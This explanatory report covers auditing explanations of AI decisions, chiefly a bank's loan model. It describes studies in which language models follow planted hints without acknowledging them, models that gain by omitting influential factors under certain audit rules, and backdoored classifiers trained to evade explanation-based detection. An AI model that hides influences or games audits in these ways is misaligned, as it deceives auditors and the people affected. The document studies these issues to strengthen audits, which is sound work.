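Even then, the intervention may not show how the model normally works. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites research in which patching changed a model's behaviour by activating a usually dormant pathway. The laboratory can get more independent evidence by making the tests more realistic without changing the model's internals. If harmful behaviour also rises in those tests, two methods with different weaknesses support the same conclusion.

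Claims that something is absent are harder to support. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that a full list of a model's features would let researchers check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. If a laboratory searches one autoencoder and finds no unit for lying, it may have missed the unit. If each training run has a 60% chance of finding it, three independent runs would all miss it only 6% of the time (0.4³ ≈ 0.06), so repeating the search helps. But if this type of autoencoder always splits lying across many units with unrelated labels, further runs would also find nothing. The laboratory can estimate that risk by training a copy of the model to lie about a known subject and checking whether its search finds a corresponding unit.

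## Reasons that language models write for their own answers

An auditor can ask a language model why it gave an answer, rather than look inside the model. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model refuses an applicant and adds, "Her debt is too high for her income." The sentence may be true, but the model produced it in the same way as the refusal, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. That sentence is likely to follow her application and the refusal whether the refusal depended on her debt or on her postcode.

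*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. This claim may be too strong, because a model can reuse some of its internal activity from earlier words when it writes later ones. But the reason it writes isn't guaranteed to describe that activity, so the reason is another output to check against the model's behaviour.

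### How the request changes the reason

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts such as film reviews. They then asked each model to edit each text just enough to reverse its decision, and gave it the edited text to classify again. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

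The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers first asked the model to name the key evidence for its decision, its edits became smaller and fell more often on passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the decision less often. A provider could therefore choose a prompt that makes the explanations look better but describe the model less accurately.

Rewording the question may not remove an error either. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares how often models predicted that a missing input would change their answers with how often it did. Under alternative wordings, the models underestimated how often their answers changed in 52 of 64 comparisons. Irrelevant context can also shift a self-report. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how aversive their situation was. All four models' ratings fell after a call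 to a tool named "reset_state", which changed nothing in the task.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A language model writes from left to right, so a justification that follows an answer can't have influenced that answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) points out that if a prompt requires the conclusion first, the model commits to an answer before writing the reasoning that would inform it. Reasoning that comes before the answer, called a *chain of thought*, can influence it. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

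Asking a model for its reasons first can also change its decision. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, asked three models to answer survey questions about affordable housing, both directly and after writing a brief explanation. The two answers differed in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons, depending on the model. Each answer came from a separate run with random sampling, so some would have differed even without the explanation. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for an explanation shifted many conversational models' choices between risky options, while more than half of the reasoning models remained stable.

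If a bank normally asks its model only for a decision, it therefore can't assume that rerunning a disputed application with "explain your reasoning first" will explain the original refusal. The second run may even approve the loan. If the bank keeps rerunning the application until it gets a refusal with a suitable reason, it is selecting an explanation, as it could with SHAP.

Even reasoning written before the answer may have little effect on it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the answer changed, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. Asking for better reasons may not help. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a prompt to explain why each step was necessary increased the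 average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6, but a measure of how much the answer depended on those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. That comparison covered one model and 100 cases.

### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence by adding one to the prompt. They ask the model a question with and without a cue, such as "A professor believes the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

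Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added hints, such as an answer suggested by an authority, and found that models followed hints that never appeared in their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

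Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. On his main measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its rate in the earlier test. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and his criteria for an acknowledgement were broader.

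The criteria for judging the reasoning matter a great deal. For the main measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for keywords such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint, and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, main measure | Acknowledged, second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
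| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A company could therefore report that its model discloses a professor's influence about half the time or nearly always, depending on the measure it chose. The main measure is better evidence, because a model can mention the professor in its reasoning and then present its answer as the result of an independent argument.

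In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an option, and a short final answer has little room for reasons. Either way, a bank that shows applicants only the final answer may leave out the more revealing text.

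### Cues that arrive in documents

Cues can also appear outside the user's question, in the emails, files and search results that a model reads when it works as an agent. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 public-weight models cues about a person's preferences, for example that he was politically conservative. The cue was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails.

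The researchers set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Their main measure is

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

Silent adoption is the share of all answers that follow the cue without recording the decision. If half of all answers follow the cue and 60% of those record the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In all 15 models, it was higher when the cue appeared in a tool result than when it appeared in a user message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The cue's text was identical within each comparison, so its content can't explain the difference.

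Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because silent adoption rose for user messages, so a smaller gap didn't mean more open reasoning. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

Gema and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as a monitor to detect answers that followed a cue. Given one such answer and one other, it rated the cue-following answer as more suspicious about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Also reading the reasoning improved this by only 1 to 2 percentage points for cues in user messages, and did not clearly help for cues in tool results. A weaker monitor gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning in every condition.

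Planted cues have the same limitation as planted causes in tests of attribution methods. A model may disclose the influence of a professor's opinion but omit that of an applicant's postcode. The cues are also artificial. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that Arcuschin and colleagues found after-the-fact rationalisation in 7% to 13% of cases on realistic prompts.

### When leaving out a factor pays

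An auditor can avoid interpreting free text by asking the model to rate each factor's influence from 0 to 1. She can then replace a factor and see how often the decision changes. Checking every factor takes many model runs, so she may concentrate on those the model rates as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this focus rewards a model for leaving factors out.

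Suppose replacing a refused applicant's income always changes the decision, an influence of 1, and replacing her postcode changes it 90% of the time, an influence of 0.9. The auditor can check one factor, using three replacement values. The report's penalty is the squared difference between its rating of that factor and the share of replacements that changed the decision.

Even an honest rating of 0.9 for postcode loses something, because three replacements can only give a share of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.03. If the auditor chooses factors in proportion to their ratings, she checks postcode 0.9/1.9 ≈ 47% of the time, so the honest report loses 0.014 on average. If the model rates postcode 0, she always checks income, and the report loses nothing because that rating is exactly right.

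Now suppose she picks the factor at random in 10% of audits. She then checks the omitted postcode 5% of the time, with an average loss of 0.9² + 0.03 = 0.84. Leaving it out now loses 0.05 × 0.84 = 0.042, about three times as much as honesty:

| Report | Average loss if checks follow the ratings | Average loss if 10% of checks are random |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Postcode left out | 0 | 0.042 |
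| Both left out | 0 | 0.092 |

The random checks don't make perfect honesty optimal. Rating postcode 0.89 would do very slightly better than the honest 0.9, but the difference hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know whether postcode had an effect.

A share of 10% is not always enough. If every factor has the same influence Δ and the auditor tries n replacements, honesty beats leaving everything out only if the random share exceeds

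1 / (1 + nΔ / (1 − Δ))

With three replacements, the threshold is 3.6% for an influence of 0.9, 25% for 0.5 and 75% for 0.1. A small share of random checks therefore protects poorly against the omission of weak influences. More replacements per check lower the threshold. If all checks ignore the ratings, honesty is the best strategy whatever the strength of the influence.

### Results for five models and four benchmarks

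Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of each factor for three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. They used 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions that require several paragraphs) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions based on several facts). They then calculated which ratings a purely score-maximising program would give:

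| How the auditor chooses checks | Honest ratings | Left out | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus for reported factors | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Regardless of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When 10% of the checks were made regardless of the ratings, about 98% of ratings were honest. Two other scoring formulas gave a similar pattern, so the incentive doesn't come from squaring the errors.

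The real models responded less consistently. When Zhang and colleagues showed them the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always chose omission under the first rule and honesty under the third. But the prompt told them to pick the highest number, so this mainly shows that they can find it. Without the numbers, they chose the honest report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, the models left out more factors when checks followed the ratings, but Zhang and colleagues treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction.

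The incentive may matter more for people than for models. A bank that knows its regulator checks only the factors named in its letters can work out that leaving a factor out avoids a check. A developer that trains a model to score well in such audits can reason the same way.

The ratings that the models gave without any incentive were often poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their scores averaged 0.965 on GSM8K, 0.783 on HotpotQA, 0.709 on BBQ and 0.458 on StrategyQA. Rating every factor 0.5 would guarantee at least 0.75, which is better than the models did on BBQ and StrategyQA. In one BBQ question, a woman and a man took a mathematics test at a job interview. Changing the genders changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer, but the model had rated gender 0, so an auditor who followed the ratings would not have checked it.

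### Using explanations to detect tampering

An explanation can expose a problem without being faithful. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) studied text classifiers with a *backdoor*, which an attacker creates by tampering with the training data. Such a classifier works normally unless a text contains a hidden trigger, such as an odd word, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose.

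Their method asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how closely the summary's wording matches the text. Suppose a review calls a film "god awful", but a trigger makes the classifier label the review positive. A summary such as "The reviewer enjoyed the film" would share almost no words with the review, so the method would flag it. The auditor sets the threshold for flagging with 256 untampered texts and doesn't need to know the trigger.

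Liu and Zou tested four kinds of trigger on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Without screening, at least 98.7% of triggered texts received the attacker's label. The table shows the percentage that still did so and escaped detection, with a range across the four triggers:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0–0.6% | 0% |
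| TREC (types of question) | 0% | 0% |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% |

The method wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of normal texts. The one bad result, 50.3%, was for a trigger written as an ordinary sentence, and it didn't recur with Mistral. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 texts contain a trigger and the method flags 3% of the others, reviewers will receive about 3,000 normal texts along with the 100 or so triggered ones.

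Detection was much worse when the attacker also trained the classifier to write summaries that matched the text. On AG News with Qwen2.5, 69% to 92% of triggered texts escaped detection, even with a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms. A second method has the classifier quote the text exactly, then tests whether the quotations are sufficient and necessary for the label. The method reduced the share that escaped to between 46% and 63%, but it needed up to 12 queries per text. It also relies on the compromised classifier to judge its own quotations.

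Liu and Zou distinguish three properties of a stated reason, which the refused loan applicant can illustrate:

- The reason is *grounded* in the input if her application really lists the debt that the model mentions.
- It *supports* the label if that debt would be a good reason to refuse her.
- It *caused* the decision if the model refused her because of the debt.

The sentence about her debt could have the first two properties even if her postcode alone decided the outcome. Liu and Zou found a strong signal of tampering when they tested the first property and a partial signal when they tested the second. They regard the third as an open problem.

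### Leads for an investigator, weak proof of cause

Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that written reasoning can remain informative for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues likewise regard a model's self-written counterfactuals as useful evidence about its behaviour but not as direct access to its reasoning. Stated reasons make good leads because they take little effort to obtain and can point to factors that an auditor hadn't thought of.

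A mention and an omission are not equally informative. Suppose postcode influences 20% of a bank's decisions. The model's reasoning mentions it in 70% of those cases, roughly Young's overall rate, and in 5% of the others. If the reasoning mentions postcode, there is a 78% chance that it had an influence:

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.78

If the explanation doesn't mention postcode, there is still about a 7% chance that postcode influenced the decision. Across 100,000 decisions, postcode would have influenced 6,000 without being mentioned. If the disclosure rate were 35.5%, as it was for the hint about a previous answer, that number would be 12,900.

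An auditor who finds postcode mentioned in the model's reasoning can change the postcode, keep the rest of the application the same and run the model several times with each version. If the decisions differ consistently, she has evidence that postcode matters without relying on the model's statement. She should run the same comparison on some applications where the model's reasoning doesn't mention postcode.

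## How to audit an explanation before relying on it

Financial auditors have long had rules for treating evidence they produce themselves differently from evidence supplied by the organization they are auditing, and most of those rules also make sense for explanations of AI models. For example, if an auditor changes the postcode on a loan application and reruns a bank's model, the result is evidence she produced herself, whereas the model's written reason for its decision is evidence the bank supplied.

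### What audit standards require of evidence

New Zealand's current version of ISA 500, the international standard on evidence for audits of financial statements, requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" (External Reporting Board, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence*, 2026). Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The standard covers financial statements, so applying it to AI models is an analogy. But *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) points out that standards for other assurance work also expect auditors to link their conclusions to sufficient and appropriate evidence.

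An explanation is relevant if it bears on the disputed claim. When the bank compared the declined applicant with the average applicant, her debt got an attribution of −3. That number helps to show why she scored below the average applicant, but it is not evidence of whether the bank penalises her neighbourhood.

The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. If the audited organisation produced the information, the auditor has to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for her purposes. Where necessary, she checks that it is accurate, complete and precise enough. Information can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose a bank hands over explanations for 9,000 refusals, but its decision log contains 10,000 refusals. All 9,000 explanations may be accurate, and the missing 1,000 may be the ones in which postcode ranked first.

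XRB warns that more evidence may not compensate for poor quality. In the earlier example, a skewed background sample shrank the debt attribution from −3 to −0.6. A thousand letters based on that sample would all understate the effect of debt, and averaging them would not correct the error. Quantity does help if the auditor tests each letter independently. If she picks 299 letters at random, checks each against the model and finds no false statement, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the bank's letters contain one, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

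Some evidence falls between "supplied" and "produced". If the auditor runs the bank's own explanation software, she does the calculation, but the bank wrote the code and may have chosen the defaults. The standard also has a rule for cases where the bank hires a consultant to explain the model, because companies often use outside experts to prepare their accounts. The auditor has to consider the expert's competence and objectivity, and whether the work supports the particular claim.

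Three other rules carry over well:

- Asking questions is ordinarily not enough to show that a material error is absent. A bank's account of its own model is an answer to a question, and so is a language model's account of its own decision.
- If two sources conflict, the auditor has to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict. She can't simply keep the more convenient one.
- A refusal to provide information can itself be evidence.

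The IAASB, the board that sets the international standard, is revising it. In August 2026 it proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging relevance and reliability (IAASB, 2026). The board prefers general principles to rules for particular technologies, so the new text is unlikely to include instructions for checking a SHAP value. The IAASB says a survey of people who use financial statements runs until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

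### Audit reports that cited the wrong case

A conclusion can cite available evidence that doesn't support it. Yoo's study, presented in July 2026, tested this with audit reports written by a language model. For each report, the model had to interpret a passage from a law or policy on AI, cite evidence for its findings and state its uncertainty. It wrote 600 reports, one for each combination of 60 passages and ten kinds of evidence package.

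Some packages contained only surface evidence, such as key sentences from the passage and notes on possible issues. Others contained internal evidence about how a second model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage. This included labels from sparse autoencoders and summaries of the words the model's intermediate layers were tending to predict. In the control condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model writing the reports, was not told about the swap, but it was instructed to cite an item only if the item directly supported a finding.

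Reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any reports, then scored 240 reports from 1 to 5. A high score is good except for misuse of evidence:

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface evidence | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
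| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

The figure of 39 is less striking than it sounds. An average misuse score of 5.00 means that every control report got the worst possible score, so the 39 are just the reports that were mostly right about the passage, which they could be because the model had the passage in front of it. The citations are better evidence. Reports cited 10.13 items on average with the right package and 9.65 with the wrong one. They cited 93.2% of the available autoencoder labels when the labels belonged to the case and 95.9% when they didn't. Labels such as "transparency" fit almost any AI law, which probably made the mistake easy.

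Yoo also used activation patching to look for the parts of Gemma that affected its answers on two simple legal distinctions. For one distinction, a few layers had an effect, but it disappeared under a different style of prompt. For the other, no layer passed the test. There was therefore very little causal evidence for the reports' many internal citations.

Supplying both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, but this package had about 23 items and the surface package about 3, so the improvement may have come from the amount of evidence rather than the combination. The larger limitation is that one small model wrote all the reports, and leading models in 2026 are far more capable. Yoo also did not test whether human auditors make the same mistake. Any audit team can check whether it does by adding a few mismatched explanations to its own files.

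### What supervisors ask of banks and insurers

Financial supervisors already expect firms to manage *model risk*, the harm that can come from relying on a flawed or misused model. Canada's rules are the most specific about explanations. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect for banks and insurers on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, a firm should decide how explainable a model needs to be when planning it, set explainability requirements during development, have reviewers evaluate the result, and give explanations to the appropriate people at deployment. The reviewers must be independent of the developers. OSFI added much of this after firms asked for more guidance on explainability.

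The record-keeping may be the most useful part for an auditor. For every model with more than negligible risk, the firm should record the version, the date it went into use, the data sources, known limitations and the date of the last review. With these records, the auditor can check whether the bank explained the same model it was using when it refused the applicant.

US supervisors ask for less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one practical way to assess whether some models are soundly designed. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that assesses loan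 applications for a bank. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information about such models.

The US guidance does contain two ideas that are useful for auditing explanations. *Effective challenge* means criticism from experts who have the knowledge to find problems, the independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. *Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what later happened. The Federal Reserve intends it as a test of performance, but an auditor can also apply it to groups of applicants.

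*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements that gives its authors' own views, is more direct about the weaknesses of explanation methods: inaccuracy, instability, failure to generalise, the lack of an agreed measure of correctness, and explanations that are plausible but misleading. It suggests that supervisors may need to require several methods for a complex model, because one may not be informative enough and different readers need different explanations. That is reasonable, but it also lets a bank choose among several answers, so somebody has to decide in advance which method to use for which question.

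They would also let banks use some hard-to-explain models that clearly perform better, as long as the bank adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests. Those tests check whether the model's outputs stay consistent, so they would not reveal an unstable explanation. SHAP's top factors can change between runs while the model and its output stay the same.

Even an explanation that a supervisor offers as a good example can leave out a lot. In one from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer can't tell whether each factor raised or lowered the premium, who the insurer compared him with, or what made up the other 10%.

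None of these documents sets out how to test whether an explanation matches the model. A bank could meet all the expectations about roles, reviews and records and still send out false reasons.

### An audit in eight steps

The procedure below is for one disputed decision, and the costs are rough estimates. If an auditor gets a result in the third column, they can't use the bank's explanation as evidence until somebody resolves the problem, although the claim may still be true.

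| Step | Ask the bank for | Stop relying on the explanation if | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim | The letter and any internal note behind it | No possible result would count against the claim | Under an hour |
| 2. Choose a method and baseline that fit the claim | The software's documentation and the reference data | The bank's figure answers another question and nobody can recalculate it | A few hours |
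| 3. Fix the settings and seeds | The configuration file and a dated plan | The bank picked its settings after seeing results | About an hour |
| 4. Confirm that the explained model is the deployed one | The model inventory and the decision log | The model doesn't reproduce past decisions and the bank can't account for it | About 150 queries, and days or weeks of waiting for records |
| 5. Rerun and vary the choices | The software and the full background data | The conclusion changes between choices that fit the claim equally well | A few minutes of computing for 20 SHAP runs |
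| 6. Apply controls | A copy of the model that she can alter, and other applicants' explanations | The software misses a planted cause, or reviewers accept another applicant's explanation | Several days |
| 7. Change the input directly | Queries to the whole decision system | The decision doesn't change as claimed | Two queries for a simple claim, thousands for a broad one |
| 8. Record every analysis tried | Logs of all runs, including discarded ones | Runs are missing or the bank reported only the favourable ones | Very little if the software keeps the log |

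Doing the steps in this order saves work and prevents cherry-picking. If the bank explained the wrong model, everything after step 4 is wasted. If the auditor varied the settings before writing down which ones count, she could pick the result she preferred. Registering a plan in advance is meant to prevent the same problem in a bank.

How many steps she can complete depends on her access to the model, but she only needs to be able to query it for step 7. For some claims, step 7 makes steps 5 and 6 unnecessary. If the bank says that a smaller debt would have reversed the decision, she can test this by running the right model once with the smaller debt, whether or not SHAP is stable. Steps 5 and 6 matter for claims that depend on an explanation method, such as a ranking of the factors.

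The whole procedure is too much work for a single small contract. But steps 2 to 6 mostly concern the software and the model version, so an auditor can do them once for thousands of letters. Checking 299 letters then takes about 600 queries if each letter needs two.

### The claim "declined because of debt"

The declined applicant, with an income of 50,000 euros and a debt of 20,000, scored 4 points and needed 6. Her letter says the bank declined her "because of debt".

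Readers could take that phrase in at least three ways, so the auditor writes each one down as a separate claim:

- Cutting her debt to 10,000 euros would have reversed the decision.
- Debt lowered her score more than anything else.
- Debt was the only reason for the refusal.

Next, she chooses a method to test each claim. To test the claim about cutting her debt, she needs to run the model with a different debt. The claim about the largest effect needs an attribution with a stated reference, and the claim about the only reason needs a search for other changes that would also have led to approval.

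General guides to explanation methods may not be precise enough for this choice. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, compares techniques for internal auditors and lists SHAP as not assuming that features are independent. That is wrong for the common marginal version of SHAP, so an auditor relying on the list could misread the attributions of related features such as postcode and ethnic origin.

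She chooses the settings before running anything. For the run with less debt, she will lower the debt from 2 to 1 and leave the income at 5. For the attribution, she will use the average approved applicant as the baseline, because the claim is about a refusal. If the model were more complicated, she would also specify the background rows, the number of samples and the seeds.

She then asks for the inventory entry and the decision log. The log should show the model version, the inputs and a score of 4, and the model she received should give the same score for the same inputs. She also resubmits about 150 other past applications, chosen at random, to check that the bank gave her the same model it uses for customers. XRB notes that some electronic records disappear after a while, so she should ask the bank early to keep the old version. If the inventory shows that the version she received went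 into use a week after the refusal, the explanation describes a model that never assessed the applicant.

Varying the choices affects the two claims differently. With a debt of 1, the applicant reaches 6 points with any income of at least 45,000 euros, so the first claim would still hold if her recorded income were off by up to 5,000 euros. The second claim depends on the reference, because her debt lowered her score by 3 points compared with the average applicant but did not lower it compared with the average approved applicant. The auditor had picked the average approved applicant as the reference, so the second claim fails.

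For the controls, she plants a known cause in a copy of the model and checks whether the bank's software finds it. She also uses Yoo's idea and gives her colleagues 40 files to review, ten of which contain another applicant's explanation. Reviewers who notice 80% of such mismatches would catch five or fewer only about 3% of the time. If they catch three, they are probably judging whether the explanations sound sensible rather than whether they fit the applicants. If an explanation describes a model's internal workings, she could add relevant checks from the circuits checklist, such as repeating the analysis with other seeds.

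The direct test is short:

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | refused |
| Debt cut to 10,000 euros | 7 | approved |
| Income raised to 60,000 euros, same debt | 6 | approved |

The second row confirms the first claim. The third row refutes the claim that debt was the only reason, because the bank would have approved her with the same debt and a higher income.

She has to run this test on the whole decision system, because the score alone may not determine the decision. Suppose the bank also refuses everyone who missed a payment in the past year, as this applicant did. Cutting her debt would raise her score to 7, but the bank would still refuse her. If a loan officer can overrule the score, the test shows only what the model would have recommended.

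A claim that one feature was the only reason for a denial is much easier to refute than to prove. An auditor can refute it by finding one change to the other features that leads to approval. To support it for a model with fourteen features, the auditor would have to try changing the other thirteen. With 20 values for each, changing one feature at a time takes 260 queries, and changing two at a time takes another 31,200. Even if none of these leads to approval, changing three features might.

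Finally, she records everything she ran, including the comparison with the average applicant, which supported the bank's wording. She also asks for the bank's log, because if the bank calculated twelve attributions for this applicant and reported one, she needs to see the other eleven. The bank's computing records can help her check that the log is complete.

The bank can still write, "We would have approved your application if your debt had been 10,000 euros and everything else had stayed the same." A fairer letter would add that an income of 60,000 euros would also have been enough. The bank could keep the claim about the largest effect only if it named the reference, as in "Compared with our average applicant, your debt lowered your score by 3 points and your income raised it by 2." It has to drop the claim that debt was the only reason.

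Even the surviving sentence doesn't show whether the bank was right to refuse her. Damen and colleagues trained a random forest to predict bad loans and used LIME to explain why the model gave one application an 82% chance of going bad. The model was right about 74% of the test loans, so even a perfect explanation method would explain a mistake in about a quarter of cases. The researchers recommend assessing explanations together with the model's accuracy.

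### Which evidence fits which claim

| Claim | Adequate evidence | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "A debt of 10,000 euros would have reversed the decision" | One run of the deployed system with only the debt changed | A large attribution for debt |
| "Debt was the only reason" | A thorough search that finds no other change leading to approval | A letter that lists only debt |
| "Debt lowered your score more than income did" | An attribution that the auditor recalculated against a stated, suitable reference | An attribution with no reference |
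| "The model does not read ethnic origin" | The deployed model's code and inputs, or many queries that vary only ethnic origin, including on unusual applicants | Past decisions alone |
| "Our letters are accurate" | A random sample of letters, each tested against the deployed model | Examples that the bank selected |
| "The language model refused her because of her debt" | Repeated runs with different debts and everything else unchanged | The reason that the model wrote |
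| "This internal unit detects fraud" | Tests on randomly chosen texts, and changes to the unit compared with changes to random units | The texts that activate it most strongly |
| "The model does not disadvantage minority applicants" | Comparisons of results between groups and between similar applicants, with attributions to help locate the cause | An attribution of zero for ethnic origin |

Legal rights to an explanation mostly cover the individual decisions near the top of the table. The last claim is about everyone the bank assesses, and no collection of individual letters can establish it.

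### Why a claim of no discrimination needs outcome tests

Damen and colleagues write that explanation techniques can identify bias in AI decisions. These techniques can help, but an attribution describes how a model uses its inputs, and discrimination also depends on how the model's decisions affect people.

Suppose the bank in the two-district town uses the formula that takes 2 points off for a southern postcode and ignores ethnic origin. The marginal SHAP value for ethnic origin is then zero for everyone, but only minority applicants lose the 2 points, because all southern applicants belong to the minority. With an income of 5 and a debt of 1, a northern applicant scores 7 and gets the loan, while a southern applicant scores 5 and does not.

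An *outcome test* compares such results directly, most simply by comparing approval rates. If the bank approves 60% of 1,000 northern applicants and 40% of 1,000 southern ones, the gap of 20 percentage points is about nine times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly account for it. But the rates don't show how much of the gap comes from differences in income or debt.

Equal approval rates can mislead too. If southern applicants earned 10,000 euros more on average and the two groups were otherwise alike, the extra income would add 2 points and cancel the penalty. The approval rates would match, but the bank would still treat a southern applicant worse than a northern one with the same finances. The auditor therefore also has to compare applicants with similar finances from the two groups.

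Another test is to compare repayment rates among borrowers who barely passed. Suppose 88% of the northern borrowers repaid their loans and 95% of the southern ones did. The bank would then be requiring a higher chance of repayment from southern applicants than from northern ones. If the 2-point penalty accurately reflects the risk, the two rates will be about the same. Whether the bank may use an accurate penalty that falls entirely on a minority is a legal question that can't be settled with repayment records or attributions.

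Attributions are useful once the auditor has found a gap, because they can divide it among the features. If she uses the same background data for everyone, completeness implies that

gap in average score = sum over all features of (average attribution in the north − average attribution in the south)

Suppose northern applicants have an average income of 5, southern applicants have an average income of 4.5, and both groups have an average debt of 1. Their average scores are 7 and 4. With all applicants as background data, income contributes an average of +0.5 in the north and −0.5 in the south, while postcode contributes +1 and −1. Income therefore accounts for 1 point of the 3-point gap and postcode for the other 2. The bank now knows to examine how the model uses postcode, and a claim that ethnic origin had no effect looks much less reassuring.

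For any of these comparisons, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, but the bank may not record ethnic origin. She may have to use a voluntary survey or a statistical estimate, and mistakes in the labels usually make a gap look smaller. If the two groups are the same size and she mislabels a random 10% of each, a true gap of 20 percentage points will appear as 16.
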